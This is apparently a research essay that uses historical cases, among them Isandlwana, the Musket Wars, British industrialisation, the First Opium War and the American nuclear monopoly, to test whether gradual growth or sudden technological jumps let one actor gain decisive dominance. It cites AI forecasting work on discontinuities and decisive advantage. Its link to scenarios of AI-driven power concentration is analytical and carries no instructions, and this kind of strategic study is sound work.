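
At Isandlwana, in southern Africa, a Zulu army destroyed a British camp in an afternoon. The British had Martini-Henry rifles and two light cannon, while most Zulus fought with spears or old muskets. But the British commander had marched off with about half his force that morning, and the rest formed a long, thin line well outside the camp. Some 20,000 Zulus went around both ends. The British were outnumbered eleven to one. Under Lanchester's square law, each British soldier would have needed to be about 120 times as effective as a Zulu to make the fight even, and breech-loading rifles did not give them nearly that much advantage.

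The victory didn't save the Zulu kingdom. Britain sent reinforcements, and in July about 5,000 soldiers formed a hollow square near the royal capital at Ulundi. Within an hour, they defeated a Zulu army two or three times as large and lost about a dozen men. Britain then divided the kingdom among thirteen chiefs and later annexed it.

At Adwa, the Italians and Ethiopians had much the same weapons. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from European suppliers, including Italy. Three Italian columns lost touch with one another in the mountains at night, and the Ethiopians overwhelmed them separately the next morning. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year. When Italy invaded again in 1935, it had aircraft, tanks and poison gas, and it took the capital within seven months.

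Omdurman is the best-known case of one-sided slaughter by modern weapons. An Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener had artillery, magazine rifles, river gunboats and more than 40 Maxim guns. The Mahdists, who then ruled Sudan, attacked it across open ground in daylight. Many had rifles, but these were mostly old and had poor ammunition. Few of the attackers got within a few hundred metres of Kitchener's main line. Nearly half of the Anglo-Egyptian dead belonged to one cavalry regiment, which charged into a hidden mass of Mahdists and fought them hand to hand.

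The battle of Omdurman led to more than half a century of British-dominated rule in Sudan. Yet in 1883 the Mahdists had destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 soldiers, even though it had modern rifles and artillery, and in 1885 they had captured Khartoum. Before Omdurman, Kitchener spent two years advancing up the Nile and building a railway across the desert to supply his army, so the industrial base behind the weapons mattered too. The Mahdists also helped him by attacking in the open by day instead of attacking at night or defending the city.

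Omdurman isn't very good evidence for dominance without a sudden jump in technology, because the Maxim gun may have been such a jump. The Zulu War is probably better evidence. Britain had only two Gatling guns at Ulundi, and they jammed repeatedly. Most of its firepower came from artillery and from single-shot rifles that had visibly improved over decades. These weapons gave Britain overwhelming power over the Zulu kingdom, though not over any European rival. Even with that advantage, Britain had suffered a disastrous defeat at Isandlwana earlier in the war.

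### The Musket Wars

In New Zealand, guns gave some Māori tribes an advantage over others that were otherwise very similar to them. The tribes fought as many as 3,000 battles and raids between about 1806 and 1845, after European traders began to sell them muskets. These Musket Wars killed between 20,000 and 40,000 people, out of a population of perhaps 100,000 or somewhat more.

The first muskets did not bring victory. In 1807 or 1808, about 500 warriors of the northern tribe Ngāpuhi, a few of them with muskets, walked into an ambush at Moremonui. Ngāti Whātua attacked before the Ngāpuhi warriors could reload and killed between 150 and 300 of them. The musket was an entirely new kind of weapon for Ngāpuhi, but a few slow muzzle-loaders did little to help an army ambushed at close range.

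The Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika survived the battle and spent the next decade trading for more guns. He visited England in 1820 and returned in 1821 with several hundred muskets acquired in Sydney. Later that year he led about 2,000 warriors south, perhaps half of them with muskets, against tribes that had almost none. They captured one fortified settlement after another, and by some accounts as many as 2,000 people died at a single settlement. In 1825 he defeated Ngāti Whātua too.

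Ngāpuhi also took many captives, whose labour produced more food and flax to exchange for guns. This feedback might be expected to make a temporary lead permanent, but European traders were willing to sell to anyone. Other tribes moved to the coast or invited traders to live with them, and prepared large amounts of flax to pay for muskets. They also redesigned their fortifications with trenches and earth banks that could stop bullets.

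By the early 1830s most of Ngāpuhi's main rivals had plenty of muskets. Ngāpuhi expeditions to Tauranga in 1832 and 1833 achieved little against defenders with muskets, and large-scale fighting became less common over the following years. Ngāpuhi had been overwhelmingly stronger than their neighbours for only about a decade. They had mostly raided for captives and revenge and then gone home, so they kept little of the land they had overrun.

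The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, had no such decade to catch up. In 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes arrived on a European ship, armed with muskets. The Moriori had no guns and decided to keep to their ancestral law against killing. The invaders killed about 300 of them, enslaved the rest and kept the islands.

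## How did slow industrial growth give a few states power over most of the world?

Ngāpuhi lost their advantage within about a decade because European traders sold muskets to anyone who could pay. The foundries, coal mines and shipyards behind European weapons were much harder to buy. Britain had built up its own over generations. By 1914, people of European descent controlled most of the world's land.

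The Industrial Revolution spread industry among many countries and left them far stronger than nearly everyone outside the group. Yet people often cite it as a reason not to expect dominance. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, which AI Impacts republished, describes people who expect AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth across many companies and countries and no single winner.

### Growth of one or two per cent a year

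Economic historians once thought that British output had shot up in the late eighteenth century, but since the 1980s they have revised their estimates down. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, gives these annual rates for Great Britain:

| Period | Growth of total output | Doubling time | Growth of industrial output | Doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1700–1759 | 0.69% | 101 years | 0.63% | 110 years |
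| 1759–1801 | 1.23% | 57 years | 1.54% | 45 years |
| 1801–1851 | 2.10% | 33 years | 3.00% | 23 years |

These rates are low, but they had a long time to compound. An economy that grows by 1.5% a year multiplies its output by 4.4 in a century and by nearly 20 in two. British industrial output in 1851 was about 12 times what it had been in 1700. Britain's total output grew by 1.31% a year between 1700 and 1870, which made it about nine times as large. Nearly two thirds of this growth came from a rising population. Output per person grew by only 0.48% a year, and by 1870 it was 2.3 times as high as in 1700.

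Growth sped up during this period, but output never jumped. Suppose the economy had grown by 5% in one exceptional year around 1801. At the previous rate of 1.23% a year, that growth would have taken about four years, so output would have been three years ahead of the trend, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. A historian who had figures only for 1759, 1801 and 1851 might see a discontinuity of 35 years, because the growth of the last 50 years would have taken 85 at the earlier rate. But that apparent jump comes from the gap between the data points.

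Broadberry attributes Britain's rise more to a lack of setbacks than to fast growth. Before the Black Death of 1348, Italy and Spain were considerably richer than Britain. Both also grew at times afterwards, but then lost much of what they had gained. Britain mostly kept its gains, and by the mid-nineteenth century its income per person was nearly four times what it had been five centuries earlier.

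Other countries didn't copy British methods at once, even though the methods were only partly secret. Broadberry describes an explanation by the economic historian Robert Allen. The new machines saved labour but burned coal, so they were profitable in Britain, where wages were high and coal was cheap, but often not in countries with low wages and expensive fuel. They became profitable almost everywhere only after engineers had improved them for decades. If Allen is right, a leader can stay ahead for a long time without withholding its technology, as long as its rivals have little reason to adopt it.

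### Did Britain's share of the world rise eightfold?

Britain's share of world manufacturing rose much faster than its growth rates might suggest. The textbook publisher Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these percentages:

| Year | Britain | France | Germany | Russia | All of Europe | United States | China | South Asia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
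| 1750 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 23.2 | 0.1 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 28.1 | 0.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 53.2 | 7.2 | 19.7 | 8.6 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 61.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 6.8 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 62.0 | 23.6 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

In 1750, China and South Asia made more than half of the world's manufactured goods, mostly by hand, and Britain made about 2%. By 1880, Britain's share was twelve times as large, and Britain made more than China and South Asia combined.

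Britain's slow industrial growth opened a wide gap with Asia partly because Asian industry shrank. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated industrial output per person on a scale that sets Britain in 1900 at 100. Between 1750 and 1860, Britain rose from 10 to 64, or about 1.7% a year, while China fell from 8 to 4 and India from 7 to 3. Cheap factory-made cloth displaced Indian cloth in export markets and much of the home market, though the break-up of the Mughal Empire and more frequent droughts probably hurt Indian industry too. The early figures for Asia are rough, since nobody at the time counted what millions of households spun and wove.

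Shares of total output moved less, because most people still worked in farming. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Share of the World’s GDP, 1CE*, China and India together produced about half of world output until the early nineteenth century. The gap in average incomes also grew slowly. The OECD's *The World Economy* puts western European incomes at more than twice those in the rest of the world by 1820. By 1913, incomes in western Europe and its offshoots, such as the United States, were more than six times as high.

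In an analysis for Forethought, Davidson uses Britain's rising share of world output as a precedent for AI. He writes that this share increased eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar increase could take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 70%. But his footnote dates Britain's rise, from 1% to 8%, to the years between 1500 and 1900.

Estimates in Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001) suggest that much of this rise came before industrialisation. They put Britain's share of world GDP at 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and about 9% in 1870. The share had therefore grown more than two and a half times by 1700, before Britain had any cotton mills. It roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870, a period that more than covers the Industrial Revolution.

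The difference matters for Davidson's argument, because in his model one country can outgrow the rest of the world only if it has more than half of world output. The United States now produces about one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. If its output grew eightfold relative to the rest, the ratio would be 8 to 3, giving it 73% of world output. Threefold growth would give it exactly half, and would give China, which starts at 1 to 4, 43%. The history of total output therefore doesn't suggest that either country would clearly pass the threshold, though AI might well shift output more than steam did, and Britain's twelvefold gain in manufacturing would be a more favourable precedent.

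### How output became power

In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argues that industrial technology encouraged conquest by making it possible with little money and few soldiers' deaths. European governments had often wanted more territory but were unwilling to spend the money or lose the soldiers needed to take it. By his estimate, Europeans occupied or controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, 67% in 1878 and 84% in 1914.

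These figures include former colonies such as the United States, so European governments ruled far less than 84% of the land in 1914. Much of the increase before 1878 came from settlers and armies moving into the interiors of North America and Australia, and from Russia's advance into Central Asia. Europeans still held little of tropical Africa beyond the coast in 1878.

Industrial states gained power abroad partly because their steamers could travel up rivers. Sailing ships could threaten ports but struggled to go upstream. In the 1820s the British used a small steamer, the *Diana*, to tow boats and chase Burmese war canoes on the Irrawaddy. In West Africa the greater obstacle was disease. Nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone between 1817 and 1836 died each year, mostly of malaria and yellow fever.

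In 1832 a British expedition took two steamers up the Niger, and about 40 of its 48 European members died. In 1854 the steamer *Pleiad* went up the same river system. Its crew took quinine regularly to prevent malaria, and all the Europeans on board survived. Both expeditions had steam engines, but Europeans needed quinine to use them effectively in West Africa.

Europeans had treated fevers with the bark of the South American cinchona tree since the seventeenth century. French chemists extracted quinine from the bark in 1820, and over the following decades doctors learned to give it before people fell ill. Plantations in Asia later made it cheap. This slow series of improvements could open up a whole region fairly quickly, because steamers had been of little use there until their crews could survive.

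The telegraph made distant territories easier to control. In the 1830s a letter from Britain took five to eight months to reach India by sailing ship. By the 1850s, steamers and railways had cut this to between 30 and 45 days. In the 1870s a telegram could arrive in about five hours. A government could learn of a revolt while it was still small and send soldiers by steamship. After 1869 those soldiers could use the Suez Canal instead of going around Africa.

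Steel became cheap after Henry Bessemer introduced a new way to make it in 1856. In the United States, a ton of steel rails cost about $166 in 1867 and $32 in 1884. Cheap steel went into railways, ships' hulls and artillery, and machine tools let factories produce rifles with standard parts in large numbers. European soldiers in the colonial battles of the late nineteenth century carried rifles produced by a supply chain that few of their opponents could match.

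Headrick's argument explains why empire became easier, but not why governments sought it when they did. Steamships, quinine and breech-loading rifles were all available by about 1870, but the rush to divide up Africa mostly came after 1880. Rivalry between European states probably had much to do with the timing, since each feared that another would take any territory it left unclaimed.

### The First Opium War

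China lost the First Opium War to Britain despite having a much larger economy. By Maddison's estimates, China produced about six times as much as Britain in 1820, and its economy was probably still more than four times as large when the war began in 1839. China also had perhaps 800,000 soldiers on paper. Britain sent about 4,000 at first and never had many more than 12,000 in China, most of them Indian, along with several thousand sailors.

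The war started over trade. The Chinese official Lin Zexu confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium that British merchants had illegally brought to Canton (now Guangzhou). Britain demanded compensation and better access to Chinese markets, and sent a fleet in 1840.

The iron steamer *Nemesis* joined the fleet that November. It belonged to the East India Company, the trading company that ruled much of India for Britain. The ship was 56 metres long and carried two heavy guns on pivots, but it could float in less than two metres of water. Its 120-horsepower engines could drive it up channels too shallow for large warships, and it could tow those warships when the wind dropped.

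In January 1841 the British attacked the forts at Chuenpi, near the mouth of the Pearl River, and a fleet of war junks nearby. A rocket from the *Nemesis* hit one junk's powder store and blew up the ship, and the British then destroyed about ten more. Nearly 300 Chinese died, while the British had 38 wounded and no dead.

China didn't give in after Chuenpi, or after losing several coastal ports. In the summer of 1842 the British took a much larger fleet, including about ten steamers, up the Yangtze. They captured Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal, cutting the main grain route from southern China to Beijing. In August, with British guns facing Nanjing, China agreed to hand over Hong Kong, open five ports to British trade and pay 21 million silver dollars.

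The battle of Zhenjiang helps explain why China's larger number of soldiers helped it so little. Nearly 7,000 British and Indian soldiers attacked the city against perhaps 4,000 defenders. Most Chinese soldiers were hundreds of kilometres away, spread over a huge empire, and had to march to any place the British attacked, while the British could carry most of their army to one place by water. Under Lanchester's square law, the army that is larger at the point of contact has a great advantage, even if its country has fewer soldiers overall.

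China also turned much less of its output into military power. Britain had the smaller economy, but its government collected about £50 million a year, while the official revenue of the Qing dynasty, which ruled China, was worth roughly £14 million. Chinese local officials collected more than this, but much of it never reached the central government.

Industry's contribution to the victory is less clear. Wooden sailing ships carried most of the British guns, and such ships would probably have beaten the coastal forts in 1800 as well. Many Chinese cannon stood on fixed mounts and couldn't follow a moving ship, and many soldiers had only bows, spears or matchlock guns, an older type of musket. The steamers mattered most on the rivers. Without them, the British could still have blockaded ports and taken islands, but would have found it much harder to bring a whole fleet up the Yangtze and threaten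 Beijing's food supply.

The victory also left Britain far from controlling China. Britain had gained enough leverage to force a few concessions, and it fought China again from 1856 to 1860 to win more. The Qing dynasty stayed in power until 1912.

### A gradual build-up and a sudden encounter

Technology can improve gradually in the leading country and still confront a weaker opponent suddenly. The *Nemesis* was a modest advance for British shipbuilders. Passenger steamboats had run since 1807, and an iron steamer had crossed the English Channel in 1822. But the defenders at Chuenpi faced the results of those decades of work within a few weeks.

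Suppose two countries start out equal in military technology and then have no contact for 80 years. One improves by 1.7% a year and the other by 0.2%. When they meet, the first has weapons 3.9 times as good as it had at the start and the second has weapons 1.2 times as good, a gap of about 3.3 to 1. The leader never made a sudden jump, but the follower would need about 600 years at its own pace to reach the level the leader has now. If someone recorded only the best weapons present in the follower's region, the leader's arrival would look like one of the largest discontinuities in history.

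China encountered industrial warfare suddenly, even though it was far from isolated. It had traded with Europeans for three centuries, and Jesuit missionaries had cast cannon for its emperors. In 1793 a British embassy brought a model of a 110-gun warship as a gift. But China's last serious fight with a European power had been in the 1680s, when its army drove the Russians out of a fort on the Amur River. Chinese officials had some information about European weapons but little recent experience of what they could do.

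The Chinese began to copy foreign ships once the fighting had started. Lin bought a foreign merchant ship to use as a warship. At Wusong in 1842, the British found Chinese junks with paddle wheels, which men inside the hull turned by hand. The builders had understood what the steamers' wheels were for, but China had no industry that could quickly supply the engines.

Like the Aztecs and Incas, China faced many improvements at once, before it could copy them or find allies. Such a disadvantage doesn't make defeat permanent. China made few military reforms in the 14 years between its first and second wars with Britain, while Japan reacted much faster after encountering steam warships.

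### Conquests before the steam engine

Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land by 1800, before steamships and cheap steel could have helped them. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that centuries of war between European rulers had already given them an advantage in gunpowder weapons. He models these wars as a tournament in which two rulers can fight over a prize, such as territory or glory. Each first decides whether to pay the fixed cost of an army and navy, then chooses how much to spend on the fight. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total military resources (the contest success function with m = 1).

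Suppose two rulers can fight over a prize worth 100, at a fixed cost of 10 each. If both can raise resources equally cheaply, each spends 25 on the fight and has an even chance of winning. Each pays 35 in total for an expected prize of 50, so war is worthwhile for both. If one ruler instead has to pay three times as much for the same resources, each would spend 18.75 in a fight, and the disadvantaged ruler would have only a 25% chance of winning. He would pay 28.75 in total for an expected prize of 25, so he stays out. Without a rival, the stronger ruler has no reason to spend anything on the fight either.

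Hoffman then assumes that rulers learn by fighting. The more they spend on war, the more chances they have to find a better weapon or tactic, which their rivals soon copy. Rulers who are evenly matched and fight constantly should therefore improve fastest. He estimates that the number of successful shots per French infantryman rose by about 1.5% a year between 1600 and 1750, much faster than productivity usually grew in that period.

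By Hoffman's count, China was at war about as often as France or Britain between 1500 and 1799, but almost always against nomads. Early guns were of limited use against fast-moving horsemen, so those wars did less to improve guns. China was also so much larger than its neighbours that few rulers could risk challenging it. In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade similarly argues that Chinese armies largely kept up with European ones until the eighteenth century, then fell behind during a long period with few major wars.

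In Hoffman's model, Europe gained power over outsiders because no single state dominated Europe. Evenly matched rivals kept improving their military technology and copying one another, so they all moved ahead of the rest of the world. A ruler who had conquered the others early might have stopped the process.

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes that military superiority explains early European expansion. He points out that the large, well-drilled armies of European wars hardly ever went overseas. The Europeans who did go were mostly small bands of adventurers and employees of trading companies. They relied on local allies, kept largely to the sea, where Asian empires had little interest in competing, and deferred to powerful rulers on land. In the Americas, disease was also a major cause of their success. The greatest conquerors in Asia during this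 period were the Ottomans, the Mughals and the Qing.

Europeans also often lost when they did challenge a strong state. The East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, and by 1690 it had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine. The Chinese commander Koxinga drove the Dutch out of Taiwan in 1662. In 1698 Omani forces captured Mombasa's fortress from the Portuguese after a siege of nearly three years. Better guns wouldn't have helped anyone who couldn't bring enough of them, so Hoffman could be right about European technology and Sharman about what happened overseas.

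Sharman's account seems better for the period up to about 1750, but Hoffman's fits the next several decades better, especially in India. The East India Company took control of Bengal after the battle of Plassey in 1757, and by 1818 it dominated most of the subcontinent. Steamers, quinine and telegraphs played no important part in this. The Company had disciplined infantry and good field artillery, but it also used bribery and exploited rivalries between Indian rulers. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000, most of them Indians, and paid for it largely with Indian taxes. Several of its opponents had hired European officers and built modern artillery of their own, which suggests that the Company's advantage in weapons was modest.

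The tools Headrick describes explain European expansion best from about 1840 onwards, when Europeans forced their way into China and later conquered the interior of Africa. Britain's growth is strong evidence for dominance without a discontinuity only in these later cases. The East India Company won most of India, a much larger gain than any of these, while Britain still made less than a tenth of the world's manufactured goods.

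### Britain and its near-peers

The same figures that show Britain leaving China and India far behind give a much less dramatic picture of Europe and North America. Bairoch's estimates allow us to divide Britain's industrial output per person by that of other countries:

| British industrial output per person, compared with | 1750 | 1830 | 1860 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 1.3 | 4.2 | 16 | 33 | 38 |
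| India | 1.4 | 4.2 | 21 | 100 | 58 |
| France | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Germany | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| United States | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The highest ratios are imprecise because India's index is only 1 or 2 in the last two columns, so rounding changes them a lot. But Britain's lead over China and India clearly widened for most of the period, while its lead over France, Germany and the United States rose to about three or four to one and then shrank. By 1913 the United States was ahead of Britain.

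Even at its peak, Britain's industrial lead didn't let it dominate another great power. In 1854 Britain and France invaded Russia's Crimean peninsula, with Ottoman help. In 1860 the two allies together manufactured about four times as much as Russia, and Britain alone manufactured eight times as much per person. Yet the allies had needed 11 months to capture the port of Sevastopol, and tens of thousands of their soldiers had died, mostly of disease. The peace treaty barred Russia from keeping warships in the Black Sea. Russia renounced that clause in 1870, and Britain did not go to war to enforce it.

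Britain had the world's strongest navy but a small army, and it could not have occupied a large European country without allies. Any attempt would also have given the remaining powers a reason to unite against it. So a lead of three or four to one gave Britain some influence and a fair amount of security in Europe. Several industrial powers held much larger leads in Africa and Asia at the same time, and they competed with one another for territory there. The British Empire eventually covered about a quarter of the world's land, but it never included France, Germany, Russia or, after 1783, the United States.

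## Have sudden jumps in weapons brought lasting dominance?

Britain's industrial lead grew gradually, so it is weak evidence about whether a sudden jump would have been enough by itself. AI Impacts' survey of discontinuities is a good place to look for test cases, although its researchers weren't studying who gained power.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

The researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, for which they offered a bounty in 2015. They then looked for historical data on some quantity connected with each candidate. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them. It counted 88 such jumps in total. Of these, 39 were worth more than a century of progress, but only 14 of the 39 broke clearly with the earlier trend. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, and Grace describes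 them in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020):

| Event | Quantity that jumped | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
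| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

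AI Impacts picked cases that looked abrupt, so it treats its counts as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. That bias matters little here, since we only need examples of jumps. But people tend to remember inventions that changed history, so they are probably more likely to suggest jumps that brought their owners power than jumps that came to nothing. The list should therefore make jumps look more powerful than they usually are. Even so, only three of the ten were weapons, and only the atomic bomb is a serious candidate for having put one state far ahead of all others.

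Jumps may often bring little power because they tend to happen in less important quantities. Grace separates the main point of a product from its other features, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7.

The Paris Gun was an extreme jump in weapons that did not bring lasting dominance. Germany used it to shell Paris from 75 miles away in 1918, the year it lost the war. The gun's shells rose 25 miles, when the previous known record was about one mile. But each shell carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

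The intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) was much more useful. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first one, the R-7, which cut the time needed for an attack between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that steady progress in rocketry could have produced this jump. A ballistic missile must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first rocket with enough range was bound to be far faster than any aircraft.

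The R-7 took many hours to prepare for launch and stood on large, exposed pads, and the Soviet Union deployed only a handful. Within about five years of introducing the ICBM, the Soviet Union had fallen behind. By late 1962 it had a few dozen ICBMs, while the United States had well over a hundred.

### How big a jump was the atomic bomb?

In 1940, no explosive was twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945, as Grace notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), the best was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of earlier progress. The estimate is still more than 3,000 years if we assume a linear trend or leave out early gunpowder.

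Early atomic bombs brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 prices, they cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,400 per ton. Including development costs raises the estimate for atomic bombs to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough, partly because the price of TNT excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb.

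Energy per kilogram also overstates the damage, because a large explosion releases far more energy at the centre of the target than is needed to destroy it. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a 20,000-ton explosion destroys about as much area as 740 separate one-ton explosions. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the same damage as the single bomb at Hiroshima.

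It was still an enormous advance for one aircraft to do as much damage as 220, but the United States already had thousands of bombers. In March 1945 fewer than 300 B-29s had burned much of Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people. Japan surrendered within days of the second atomic bomb, but it had already lost most of its navy and its overseas trade, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. The bombs may have shortened a war that the United States was already winning.

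### From one bomb to an arsenal

The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official figures. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher ones, perhaps because the two counts were taken at different times of year.

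| Year | Bombs, official figure | Bombs, Gartner's figure | Total explosive power (million tons of TNT, official) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

Not all of these bombs were ready for use. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), planners thought it would take about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, but in 1947 the armed forces lacked enough trained teams to assemble even the few they had. Few people knew the true state of the stockpile. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which even Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed the bombs, asked whether the country had five, fifty or five hundred.

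Delivering the bombs was also difficult. Each weighed about five tons, and only a modified B-29 with a specially trained crew could carry one. Jacob Battle writes in a West Point publication that in 1947 the Strategic Air Command had 22 such aircraft and no access to the bombs, which a civilian commission controlled. Weapons and Warfare's *B-29 and B-36* adds that the B-29 was too slow to avoid jet fighters and couldn't reach Soviet targets from the continental United States. An attack would therefore have depended on bases in places such as Britain.

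General Curtis LeMay took over the Strategic Air Command in October 1948. In January 1949 he ordered his crews to simulate a night attack on an airfield near Dayton, Ohio. They faced no enemy fire, but by his account not one aircraft completed the mission as planned.

### What the planners expected

In May 1949 a committee of senior officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed the then-current American war plan, in which bombers would attack 70 Soviet cities within about 30 days. Its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its control, and thought it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight.

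The attack also wouldn't have stopped the Soviet army from advancing quickly into western Europe and the Middle East, although the army would have weakened as it ran out of fuel and equipment. All these estimates assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target. Harmon and colleagues still concluded that the advantages of using the bomb early would be "transcending", because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

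Their doubts about surrender seem reasonable. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, ten times as many as the committee expected the attack to kill, and had kept fighting. Germany had also withstood heavier bombing. If each atomic bomb did as much damage as 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs, as at Hiroshima, the 170 bombs of 1949 were equivalent to about 360,000 tons. The Allies had dropped about 1.4 million tons on Germany, and it surrendered only after their armies had overrun it. This comparison probably understates the atomic bombs' effect, since the Soviet Union would have suffered the damage in a month rather than over several years. But many of the bombers would have been shot down or lost their way.

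### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals between western Germany and the parts of Berlin held by the United States, Britain and France. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not deter this direct challenge, and it had not stopped communists from taking power across eastern Europe, most recently in Czechoslovakia that February.

In July the United States sent about 60 B-29s to Britain. Newspapers described them as atomic bombers, but none had been modified to carry an atomic bomb. Meanwhile American and British transport aircraft supplied West Berlin, eventually delivering about 2.3 million tons of food, coal and other goods. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

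It is hard to say how much the bomb contributed to this outcome. Soviet forces harassed the transport aircraft but didn't shoot them down, perhaps partly because they feared a war in which the United States would use atomic weapons. But they had other reasons to avoid war with the West, and the airlift's success had made the blockade pointless. At most, the monopoly gave the United States enough leverage to protect a position it already held.

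### Spies, uranium and the end of the monopoly

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had recently judged mid-1953 the most likely date, so the American government had less time to exploit its lead than it expected.

Spies had helped the Soviet project a great deal. The most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed secrets from there.

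Fuchs's most useful information was about implosion. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium into another to start the chain reaction, but this method is too slow for plutonium, which would begin to react early and blow itself apart. Scientists at Los Alamos had to surround a ball of plutonium with explosives shaped to squeeze it evenly from all sides. In June 1945 Fuchs gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of this design. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the Soviet project, insisted on copying it because the Americans had shown that it worked.

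In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. It couldn't save more because Soviet engineers still had to produce plutonium, which meant finding uranium, much of it in occupied Germany and eastern Europe, and then building reactors and a chemical plant. Their first large reactor started up only in June 1948. Soviet scientists could also design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested one that was lighter and considerably more powerful than their copy of the American bomb.

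One or two more years of monopoly could have mattered a lot. By the official count, the American stockpile reached 299 bombs in 1950 and 438 in 1951, so the United States might have had the 400 bombs its planners wanted before any rival had one. But this growth was partly a response to the Soviet test and the Korean War, and without them the United States would probably have built fewer bombs.

### Did the United States decline to use a decisive advantage?

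People who think the United States could have turned its nuclear monopoly into lasting dominance can point out that after the Second World War it alone had the bomb, produced nearly half of the world's manufactured goods and lay almost entirely beyond the reach of Soviet forces. Its nuclear stockpile was small partly by choice. It built only four bombs in 1947, but with better designs and more urgency it built 123 in 1949. It had also sent most of its soldiers home after the war. Some officials proposed a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the government rejected the idea.

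The opposite view is that the United States never had a decisive advantage to turn down. With 13 bombs, or even 50, it could have destroyed some cities but couldn't have conquered the Soviet Union or kept the Soviet army out of western Europe. Stopping the Soviet bomb project might have taken fewer bombs, but American intelligence knew little about where the reactors and laboratories were.

The second view fits Bostrom's definition better, at least until 1948, because the definition concerns what an actor can do, and the planners doubted that they could force a surrender even in 1949. The first view is more convincing as a claim about opportunity. A government that cared about nothing else could probably have had hundreds of bombs and enough bombers to deliver them by about 1948. But that advantage would have come from several years of production as well as the jump in 1945.

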